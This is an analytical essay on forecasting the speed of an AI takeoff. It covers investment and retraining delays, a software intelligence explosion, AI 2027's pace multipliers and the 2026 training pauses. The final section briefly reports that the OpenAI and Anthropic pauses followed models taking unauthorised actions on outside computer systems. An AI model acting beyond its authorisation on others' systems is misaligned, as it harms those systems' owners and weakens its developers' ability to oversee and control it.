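In the model so far, doubling the inputs doubles output. If investment also pays for research that raises productivity, output can more than double, and the growth rate then rises with the size of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu show that this leads to a finite-time singularity (output becomes infinite at a finite date) when the returns to research and the returns to the other inputs add up to more than one. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives the same condition for a similar model. If the returns to research are 0.32, as estimated for the United States, the returns to the other inputs need only exceed 0.68.

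A sharp investment delay removes the singularity, but a smoothed one preserves it. Both results follow from a short derivation that does not depend on the time-to-build literature. Without a delay, the equation K′ = K², with K = 1 at the start and time t in years, has the solution K = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year.

With a sharp delay, the equation is K′(t) = K(t − τ)². During the first τ years, the right-hand side depends only on values of K from before the start, which are all finite, so K is finite at τ. The same reasoning applies to each later interval of τ years, so K never becomes infinite, though it grows faster than any exponential. If τ is one year and K was constant at 1 before the start, K is 2 after one year, 4.3 after two, 13 after three and 78 after four. Eventually, the logarithm of K roughly doubles every τ years.

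With a smoothed delay, realised investment moves towards K² at the speed η. Combining the equations gives

K″ + ηK′ = ηK².

Once K is very large, the middle term is negligible, and the remaining equation has a solution K = 6/(η(T − t)²), which becomes infinite at date T. The smoothed delay lets a little investment through almost immediately, and when K is large enough, that is enough to sustain explosive growth.

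*Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE* (2020) replaces the sharp investment delay in a business-cycle model with a smoothed delay of one or two stages, which turns the model into a system of ordinary differential equations. Adding stages while keeping the mean total delay fixed brings the smoothed delay closer to a sharp one. By the same derivation as above, the singularity remains for any finite number of stages. It also remains with a sharp delay if part of the loop bypasses the delay and can accelerate by itself.

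A forecaster will usually care more about the dates of finite milestones. For the same equation and a mean delay of one year, a calculation gives:

| | K reaches 2 (years) | K reaches 10 (years) | Time between (years) | K becomes infinite (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Smoothed delay | 0.81 | 2.01 | 1.20 | 2.85 |
| Sharp delay | 1.00 | 2.79 | 1.79 | Never |

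Both delays postpone the first milestone by half a year or less, but they make the time between the milestones three to four and a half times as long. No single relative speed fits these figures, because the same delay slows the economy more as growth accelerates. Under the smoothed delay, the economy runs at 0.62 of its undelayed speed up to the first milestone and at a third of its undelayed speed between the two. Scaling the growth rate by a constant factor is therefore accurate for a delay inside an exponential loop, but on an accelerating path it understates how much the delay lengthens the later part of takeoff.

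### Adjustment costs in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* represents slow construction as an extra cost of building quickly, called an adjustment cost. Money buys capital at once, but less of it when the economy is trying to expand faster. For physical capital other than computing hardware, the equation is

I_K = I_k + a_K·I_k²/(2K),

where I_K is what the economy spends, I_k is the new capital it gets, and a_K is roughly the time in which the capital stock could double without serious extra cost.

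In Erdil and Besiroglu's simple economy, adjustment costs slow long-run growth in exactly the same way as their delay. If the economy spends a fixed share of its output on new capital and nothing wears out, dividing the adjustment-cost equation by K gives λ + (a_K/2)λ² = As. Dividing their polynomial by η gives λ + λ²/η = As. The two are identical when 1/η = a_K/2, so an adjustment parameter of two years slows growth as much as a mean delay of one year. With adjustment costs, however, growth depends on current rather than past spending. It responds immediately when spending changes, and the oscillations that Bambi found do not occur.

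Computing hardware has a steeper cost:

I_Q = Q/(χ·a_Q·H) × ((a_Q·I_q·H/Q + 1)^χ − 1).

Q is the stock of computing capacity, H is the capacity that a dollar buys, I_q is the spending that results in hardware, I_Q is the full cost including the friction, and a_Q again sets the time scale. Epoch AI considers values above 2 for the exponent χ, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to get from construction to production. If χ is 3 and a_Q is one year, for example, adding as much capacity in a year as already exists costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and adding four times as much costs 10.3 times.

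Epoch AI suggests that users run a scenario with severe adjustment costs, and lists the size of these costs for computing hardware among the model's highly uncertain inputs. Judging from the equations, scarcer hardware would slow the growth of the largest training run from the start, so the first automation milestone should come later. Because the cost per chip rises with the pace of expansion, the friction should be greatest when automation makes investment most attractive. The takeoff should therefore also last longer, and its duration would probably increase proportionally more than the time to the first milestone. The planner in *GATE* can reduce these effects by buying hardware early, since it foresees the demand and spreading purchases out makes them cheaper.

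Higher adjustment costs would not remove a finite-time singularity. These costs rise as a power of the speed of expansion, so enough extra output can always cover the cost of faster growth. The standard version of *GATE* avoids the singularity by holding technology outside AI constant. Epoch AI chose this partly because letting research improve that technology would, under many settings, make growth hyperbolic and future consumption unbounded.

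The friction also applies to only part of the feedback loop. In *GATE*, better software immediately raises the effective compute of every installed chip, with no adjustment cost, although in practice a developer may have to train a new model before benefiting.

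## Retraining time in a software intelligence explosion

If a developer has to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, progress involves a delay even when nobody needs to build a chip factory. The delay matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and the resulting software makes progress ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Software here covers algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools built around a model. Construction times don't affect such a loop, so the months that a large training run takes are one of the few frictions left in it. (Another is a shortage of computation for experiments.)

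### How software could speed up without more chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from AI that can do every task in AI research. They expect that the chips used to train it could then run enough copies to match millions of top human researchers. Software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and they roughly estimate that it would double every month or two after automation.

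Whether progress then accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half. Each later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.

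Software progress accelerates if r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, is above one. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise this to between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole, to include improvements that the data miss, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips limits experiments. So acceleration is uncertain even before accounting for training time.

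One objection is that each generation of AI may be able to design only a somewhat better successor, and then has to wait months for it to be trained. Eth and Davidson reply that training runs can get shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Developers would also have a strong reason to prefer short runs, since models would quickly become outdated. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. But they concede that sustaining the acceleration might take all of the efficiency gains, leaving none for shorter runs.

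### Four generations of models

Suppose takeoff consists of four generations of AI. Research for the first takes eight months, and each generation halves the research time for the next. The table adds a training run to each generation, first for a case where every run takes three months, then for one where the first run takes three months and each later run takes half as long as the one before.

| Generation | Research only (months) | With a fixed three-month run (months) | With runs that halve (months) |
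|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Second | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Fourth | 1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Total | 15 | 27 | 20.6 |

With the fixed three-month training run, the first generation arrives at 73% of the research-only speed and the fourth at 25%. No later generation can take less than three months. A training time that doesn't shrink therefore caps the speed, here at four generations a year, and the acceleration falls toward zero. With research alone, every generation after the fourth would arrive within one more month.

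If the length of training runs halves with each generation, every generation takes 1.375 times as long as it would without retraining. This is rate scaling with a relative speed of 0.73, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly.

A three-month delay outside the loop would slow progress much less. If the company's own AI researchers get each generation as soon as the research is finished, and only customers wait three months, customers receive the fourth generation after 18 months. That is seven months after they receive the first, the same interval as with no delay. With training inside the loop, the interval grows to 16 months, or to 9.6 if each training run takes half as long as the one before.

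The example assumes that research stops during training, whereas real developers keep improving algorithms with the AI they already have. Its maximum speed also limits only how often new generations arrive. The capability gain from one generation to the next can still grow if researchers find more improvements during each training run than during the previous one.

### Forethought's theoretical estimate

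The example assumes that training runs get shorter without any tradeoff. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accounts for the tradeoff. It starts from N, the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles, so a smaller N means faster acceleration. Forethought's central estimate is about five, but N could be as low as two or above ten.

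Progress now has two steps, improving the software and retraining the AI, so doubling the overall pace means halving the time each takes. Five software doublings halve the research time, as before. A sixth doubling, used to make training more efficient, lets the developer train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time. The pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

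The extra doubling has the same effect as rate scaling. Let n count the doublings that go into capability, and let v be the initial pace. Without retraining,

dn/dt = v × 2^(n/N).

With retraining, only N of every N + 1 doublings go into capability, so

dn/dt = (N/(N + 1)) × v × 2^(n/N).

With retraining, capability follows the same path at N/(N + 1) of the speed. Every interval is therefore 20% longer for N = 5, 50% longer for N = 2, and twice as long for N = 1. Retraining slows an explosive takeoff far more than a gradual one, but progress that would have accelerated without retraining still accelerates with it.

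Forethought's estimate treats research and training as strictly sequential, which makes the delay too long because the two overlap. But it assumes that developers can spread a training run over enough parallel chips to finish it quickly. If they can't, Forethought notes, retraining could slow the explosion much more. The estimate also assumes that research takes longer than training. In early 2025, training a leading model took about three months, while one to two years passed between frontier models.

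### The spreadsheet model

Forethought also simulated the explosion in a spreadsheet, where retraining has a much larger effect. The simulation begins when a 100-day training run of 10^29 operations has just produced AI that can automate AI research. At that point software doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the pace of 2025.

Half of the computation then goes to research and half to training the AI further. As the algorithms improve, each new operation adds more to the total effective training. The total grows slowly at first because most of it still comes from the initial 100 days. It is 1.6 times the starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. The AI's research productivity rises in proportion to this total, so new algorithms increase productivity only as the AI is trained with them.

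In the comparison version, new algorithms raise productivity at once and all the computation goes to research. Forethought measures the time until capability becomes infinite, which stands in for whatever limit progress would really reach. The results, in months, are:

| N | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
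| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and it lasts more than ten months unless the inputs are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and generally lasts more than seven months. As with smoothed investment delays, the path still becomes infinite at a finite date.

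It is unclear how much of the slowdown comes from waiting for training. In the version with retraining, only half the computation goes to research, which should slow progress by itself, yet Forethought says both versions start with the same software doubling time of 35 days.

Some improvements don't need a new training run. Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model take effect almost immediately, and perhaps fine-tuning does too. If these improvements made up a large part of software progress, the explosion could be much faster than in the version that includes retraining time.

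### Why the two estimates differ

The 20% estimate assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. By the time software improves ten times as fast as in 2025, a three-month run would take about nine days. The spreadsheet also starts at ten times the 2025 pace, but with a run that still takes 100 days. Its version with a 30-day run produces a slowdown between these two cases.

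Forethought therefore expects retraining to matter more if AI automates research suddenly, before developers have had a reason to shorten their training runs. If automation comes gradually, developers shorten their runs beforehand, so retraining causes little friction once the explosion begins. But on the same chips, cutting a run from 100 days to ten also cuts its computation to a tenth, and the lost computation could have made the model more capable. Full automation should then come somewhat later, though the takeoff after it should be faster. A forecaster who applies the 20% correction only to takeoff leaves out this delay to full automation.

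In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) later applied the theoretical rule to a larger simulation of progress after full automation, with a limit on how good software can get. Replacing N with N + 1 to account for retraining hardly changes their results. The chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without. For at least ten years' worth, it is 19% with retraining and 17% without. These differences are probably noise rather than a sign that retraining makes fast progress more likely, since the paper's main results, also without retraining, are 57% and 18%.

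The effect is small largely because the simulated acceleration is slow. In the notation of Davidson and Houlden,

N = 1/(p × (1 − 1/r)),

where p is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the amount of AI labour doubles. Their median values are 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r, which make N equal to 20. Adding one to 20 lengthens the explosion by only 5%. Even the most extreme values in their ranges give an N of 2.3, which would lengthen it by 43%. (They also mention a rough median of five for N, which doesn't match these inputs.) And in simulations where progress slows down, the rule works the other way, because developers can afford longer runs and progress slows less.

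Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed after automation already includes training time, so the test covers only how that speed changes afterwards. It doesn't show what would happen if training runs still took 100 days when the explosion began, the case in which the spreadsheet showed the large effect.

### Simulating the training run

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, made a similar correction in August 2026. Its model had not counted the time it takes to retrain AI systems with new algorithms during takeoff. The model now simulates the leading AI system's training run, and software improvements take effect only after training.

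Takeoff became "somewhat slower" as a result, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. This agrees with Forethought's finding that retraining matters most when acceleration would otherwise be extreme. Lengthening every takeoff by the same percentage would not capture this larger effect on fast takeoffs.

The idea came from research for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Simulating a training run also lets forecasters estimate the effect of a policy that reduces the computation available for AI development. With fewer chips, a developer needs longer to train the same model, so a limit on computation now slows the simulated loop through training as well as research.

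### Minimum and maximum takeoff lengths

Retraining may not be the only sequential step that the model left out, since real AI research has many more interacting stages than the equations represent. Brendan Halstead allows for such steps by requiring a random quarter of the simulated takeoffs to last at least six months. Takeoff here is the period from the Automated Coder to AI that matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project cites its own earlier omission of retraining as an example of what forecasters can overlook.

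Halstead also limited how long takeoff could last, because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and any unprecedented speed-up in chip production. Halstead thought that including them would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. For each simulation, Halstead drew a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or infinity, with equal probability, and moved the later milestone to an earlier date if takeoff exceeded that maximum.

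The table compares these limits with a six-month delay before takeoff and a relative speed of 0.75 throughout it. All lengths are in months.

| Simulated length | Fixed delay before takeoff | Relative speed of 0.75 | Six-month minimum | Two-year maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 6 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| 72 | 72 | 96 | 72 | 24 |

Unlike a fixed delay, a minimum takeoff length doesn't change when the first milestone occurs. It postpones the second milestone only when takeoff would otherwise be shorter than the minimum. Scaling the growth rate, by contrast, adds the most time to the slowest takeoffs and very little to one that lasts a few weeks. No single delay or relative speed can reproduce the effect of a minimum across simulations with different takeoff lengths.

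Halstead's probabilities also make the limits milder than they first appear. The minimum stretches a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than six months, so such takeoffs keep three quarters of their original probability. The maximum halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the probability of one longer than ten years to a quarter of its original value. Neither limit changes anything between six months and two years, so if the median takeoff in the simulations lies in that range, it does not change.

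Halstead adjusted the forecast for the start of takeoff separately. The model's probability that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 was 70%, rising to nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead considered this overconfident, lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, and reweighted the simulations to match. Reweighting can also change the distribution of takeoff lengths if simulations with a late start tend to have slower takeoffs.

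A minimum takeoff length is the right correction only if the missing steps can happen alongside the progress the model already includes. Six months of extra work that overlaps completely with a one-year takeoff doesn't lengthen it. But if research has to stop during that work, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the forecaster should add six months to every simulated length. Training runs of a fixed length would justify a more definite minimum. If a takeoff needs four new generations, each with a three-month training run that must finish before the next begins, it must last at least a year.

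## AI 2027 at 65 percent speed

A forecaster can also measure frictions from outside a model, by checking how far events fall behind the forecast. The AI Futures Project did this with its best-known work, *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might develop from April 2025 onwards. In their scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes place over the course of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

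*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) graded the scenario's first nine months. It concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. It then slowed the rest of the scenario to that pace, which makes it the clearest published use of rate scaling.

### Computing the multiplier

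The pace multiplier can serve as the relative speed s in the rate-scaling formula only if it is the time the scenario took to reach a given level divided by the time it really took. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, so six months of real time produced about two months of scenario progress, a multiplier of about a third.

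The ratio of actual to predicted gains can differ from the ratio of speeds. If a quantity is predicted to double twice in a year but doubles only once, it gains a third of the predicted amount but grows at half the predicted speed.

Progress relative to the scenario varied widely between metrics. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software, scores rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 in the scenario, but the best actual model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing capacity grew roughly on schedule, although the forecasters doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

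The average depends on how the forecasters group these results. Averaging within categories first gives 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing capacity. The AI Futures Project prefers the category figures because it is less uncertain about how much computation companies will have than about what AI they can build with it. That is a good reason not to let seven similar predictions dominate, but with only 15 predictions, the multiplier is imprecise either way.

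The multiplier for a single metric depends on the reference curve. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central trajectory from the scenario's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the forecasters first published, which contained an error. The shape of the curve also matters. For the end of 2026, the original model gives a horizon of about three working weeks at the scenario's speed, while a trajectory built by hand in the newer AI Futures Model gives about a year, so a horizon that is on schedule for the first curve can be far behind the second.

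### Stretching the calendar

The forecasters later published the formula they use to convert a multiplier into a date. It counts from April 2025, when the scenario appeared, so t0 is 2025.25. The start of the scenario's takeoff, at 2027.0, moves to

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/0.65 = 2027.94,

or December 2027. The end, at 2028.0, moves to 2029.48, or June 2029. A takeoff of 12 months becomes one of 12/0.65, or about 18 months. These are the dates in the February grading, which has takeoff running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

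A fixed delay with the same new starting date would be 11 months long. It would end the takeoff in December 2028, about half a year earlier than the rate scaling does. The choice of average matters about as much as the choice of form:

| Multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (lowest category average) | April 2028 | December 2029 | 21 |
| 0.65 (the figure used) | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 |
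| 0.75 (mean of single predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 |
| 0.84 (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 | 14 |

Nine months of data cannot show that the slowdown will continue. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI was about three months behind schedule at the end of 2025. The grading would have looked the same if something had delayed the industry by three months in 2025 and progress had then resumed at full speed, but takeoff would run from April 2027 to April 2028. Extending the multiplier instead starts takeoff eight months later and makes it half a year longer, without any further evidence.

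### Slower growth of computation and research staff

The AI Futures Project adjusted the estimate of late 2027 to mid-2029 because it expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. It had explained the reasons in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. The multiplier couldn't reflect this friction because computing capacity had grown almost on schedule in 2025.

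To add the slowdown in inputs, the forecasters first chose model settings that reproduced the stretched takeoff without it. When they then switched the slowdown on, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, starting about six months later and ending about a year later than before.

At this precision, a multiplier of 0.53 from April 2025 would give the same two dates. But it would get the path wrong, because it implies that progress was already running at about half the scenario's speed in 2025. It would also get the cause wrong, because it slows everything at once, including research on algorithms and the help that AI gives to researchers. Slower growth of computation leaves existing chips and AI systems in use, and affects other sources of progress only through their need for more chips.

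The two inputs should also matter at different times. In the AI Futures Model, human researchers become obsolete once AI can choose research directions as well as the best of them, so slower hiring should delay the start of takeoff more than it lengthens the later stages. A shortage of computation for experiments becomes more important as AI automates coding, and it can slow research throughout the takeoff.

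Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how one slower input affects METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon Y depends on training computation C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computation. If E is the computation for experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ measures the returns to more experiments and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments keep a constant share of total computation, and the horizon is a power of effective compute, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computation. Halving one halves the other.

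A slowdown in computation that begins later is therefore rate scaling with a later t0. For example, if the horizon grows at a third of its earlier rate from 2028, a milestone due in 2028 still arrives then, one due in 2029 arrives in 2031, and one due in 2030 arrives in 2034.

A slowdown in the growth of computation delays harder milestones more. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which computation keeps growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches 80% reliability later than 50% and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

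The slowdown does not take full effect immediately. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, which accounts for nearly half of the growth in effective compute. By that estimate, halving the growth of training computation would at first slow the horizon's growth to about three quarters of its old rate. The rate would fall to half once the slower growth of experiments had also slowed algorithmic progress, which takes months in the model. If human researchers also contribute to that progress and their number keeps growing as before, the rate eventually falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

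To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly constant. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose almost in a straight line with training computation, and a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for each family and benchmark. The line flattened somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two model families decisive evidence.

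Their model also deliberately excludes the possibility that AIs doing research speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. It describes a slowdown before takeoff, and its large delays would shrink if this feedback loop started before the milestone.

### A wrong starting level that looks like a slow rate

Some of the shortfall against *AI 2027* came from a lower starting level rather than slower progress. One graded metric is uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up work. In the scenario, uplift for AI software research reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. After the scenario came out, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The AI Futures Project also lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting date. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate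 for April 2025.

If we interpret this as a growth rate, nine months passed with no progress along the scenario's curve, so the multiplier is about zero and takeoff never arrives. It could also mean that the scenario's starting level was too high. In that case, if uplift has grown at the predicted speed since then, it will stay nine months behind the scenario.

A second grading can distinguish a fixed delay from a slower growth rate. Suppose that uplift minus one doubles every five months, as predicted, but starts at half the assumed level. It is then always five months behind the forecast. The apparent speed multiplier rises from 0.44 after nine months to 0.69 after 16 and 0.79 after 24, even though the growth rate never changes. A slower growth rate would give roughly the same multiplier each time.

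In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its revised starting estimate partly explained why uplift scored so much lower than the other metrics. It said that uplift was still behind schedule, but that the revision made the "pace" framing less natural for that metric.

Its new method for predicting the Automated Coder avoids the problem by estimating the level and the speed separately. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a coding uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. If today's uplift were only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date would slip by 23 months. If the doubling time were instead ten months, the date would slip by 21 months. The two errors delay the first milestone almost equally, but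 only the longer doubling time would lengthen the intervals after it.

Revisions to a forecast can also combine a change in growth rate with a fixed shift in dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the median date of the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved it from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had reduced the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to four, which makes every later doubling 1.4 times as fast. Kokotajlo had also reduced the horizon needed for the Automated Coder from three years to one. On an exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, this second change brings the date forward by about six months without changing the growth rate.

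### The second grading and its condition

By August 2026, the multiplier had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which metrics were used and how they were averaged. The forecasters' formula gives a date of mid-2027 for the Automated Coder if the multiplier is 75%, and early 2028 if it is 60%, Kokotajlo's alternative figure. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight, moving the Automated Coder forecast one month earlier because of it.

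A fixed delay would produce this increase. An industry that lost three months in 2025 and then kept to the scenario's speed would have a multiplier of about 80% by August 2026. But the forecasters also stopped grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computation. Dropping a large miss raises the average by itself, so we cannot tell from the two gradings whether the friction was a delay or a lower speed.

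The average also includes metrics with little bearing on takeoff. The scenario's biggest error was about public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. Public attention may affect regulation, but a low score on that metric is weak evidence that AI will learn to code later than the scenario predicts.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also made the group's dates conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters consider this more informative than estimating how likely various slowdowns are.

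The pace multiplier doesn't fit this condition neatly because it compares the scenario with what actually happened, including any deliberate slowdown. If a company stops training for a month, the multiplier falls, although the stop isn't evidence of what is technically feasible. Few such stops affected the predictions for 2025, but the training pauses of 2026 could distort a later grading. Anyone forecasting technical feasibility should remove the effect of these pauses from the multiplier, while a forecast of real dates should account for future pauses.

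### Carrying the multiplier into takeoff

Suppose the speed of progress depends only on the current level of AI, C, so that dC/dt = f(C). If a friction multiplies f(C) by 0.65 at every level, the whole trajectory, including takeoff, takes 1/0.65 (about 1.54) times as long. This holds even with the feedback loop, because the friction slows the loop in the same proportion as everything else.

The gradings measured the friction only at the levels that AI passed through in 2025 and early 2026, when people still did most of the research. Suppose human work contributes a speed of 1 and AI adds an average of 3 during takeoff. If only the human part runs at 0.65, progress before takeoff is at 65% of the forecast speed, but the total speed during takeoff is 3.65 instead of 4, so a 12-month takeoff lasts 13 months instead of the 18 it would last if both parts ran at 0.65. If the human part is on schedule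 and only the AI part runs at 0.65, takeoff lasts 16 months, and progress before takeoff gives no warning of the delay. So a multiplier measured before takeoff is useful for dating its start, but of little use for estimating its length unless the same friction also acts on AI's own contribution.

In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected full coding automation in 2029, later than in the corrected scenario, but thought superintelligence would follow in about one year, instead of the two years in the stretched takeoff. Lifland's median takeoff was about two years.

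Evidence from November 2026 suggests that the speed has already changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

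Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from the report that AI now speeds up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In *AI 2027*, the same speedup comes five months later. On this measure, 19 months of real time have produced 24 months of scenario progress, a multiplier of 1.26. Nine months earlier, the same group was stretching the scenario's timeline with a multiplier of 0.65.

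Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of such an acceleration by November. All the forecasters now think AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. When they kept only the simulations that matched the November acceleration of 1.7, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates, because it implies that the acceleration has grown more slowly than in a typical simulation that matches only the November figure.

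The new estimate has its own weaknesses, since it concerns one company and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3. Levels and rates are also easy to confuse here. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, at the model Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. Such a jump would bring every later milestone forward by the same amount, the reverse of a fixed delay. A faster rate is the better explanation only when the scores of unreleased models are included.

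Other assessments point to slower progress. The same blogger, thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicts. If Naam's measure is the better guide to automated research, the appropriate multiplier is still well below one.

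## The training pauses of 2026 as a test of the fixed delay

A pause of P months looks like the simplest fixed delay, because everything afterwards should come P months late. OpenAI and Anthropic provided a test of this in 2026, when they stopped parts of their AI development after models took unauthorised actions on outside computer systems.

### What stopped and what continued

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). RL is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The company also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*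 (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest RL run stayed on hold until August 28 and that on September 1 the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

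A second pause followed within weeks. It covered RL training and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, and ended on October 1 after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most RL had resumed by the end of August, while some environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring. The company had also paused and restarted cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models.

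By December, Anthropic had added a longer delay, moving the start of pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* puts this delay at six weeks or more and says no safety incident caused it. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

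Neither company's own account of the summer pauses mentions a halt to data-centre construction or chip purchases.

### When a pause delays everything

Suppose that effective compute grows exponentially and that input i supplies a share w_i of the growth in its logarithm. If input i stops for a time P_i and then grows as before, the lasting delay is

L = Σ w_i P_i.

The shares add up to one, so the delay L equals the pause P only if every input stops for the whole pause. If any input keeps growing and the company can fully use that growth afterwards, the delay is shorter than the pause.

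If hardware supplies 60% of the growth and software 40%, a six-month pause in software progress sets overall progress back by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months. If the company keeps training models on the growing stock of hardware, progress runs at 0.6 of its normal speed during the pause. A milestone due three months into the pause then arrives after five, and every milestone due more than 3.6 months after the pause begins arrives 2.4 months late. A partial pause therefore acts as rate scaling while it lasts and as a fixed delay afterwards.

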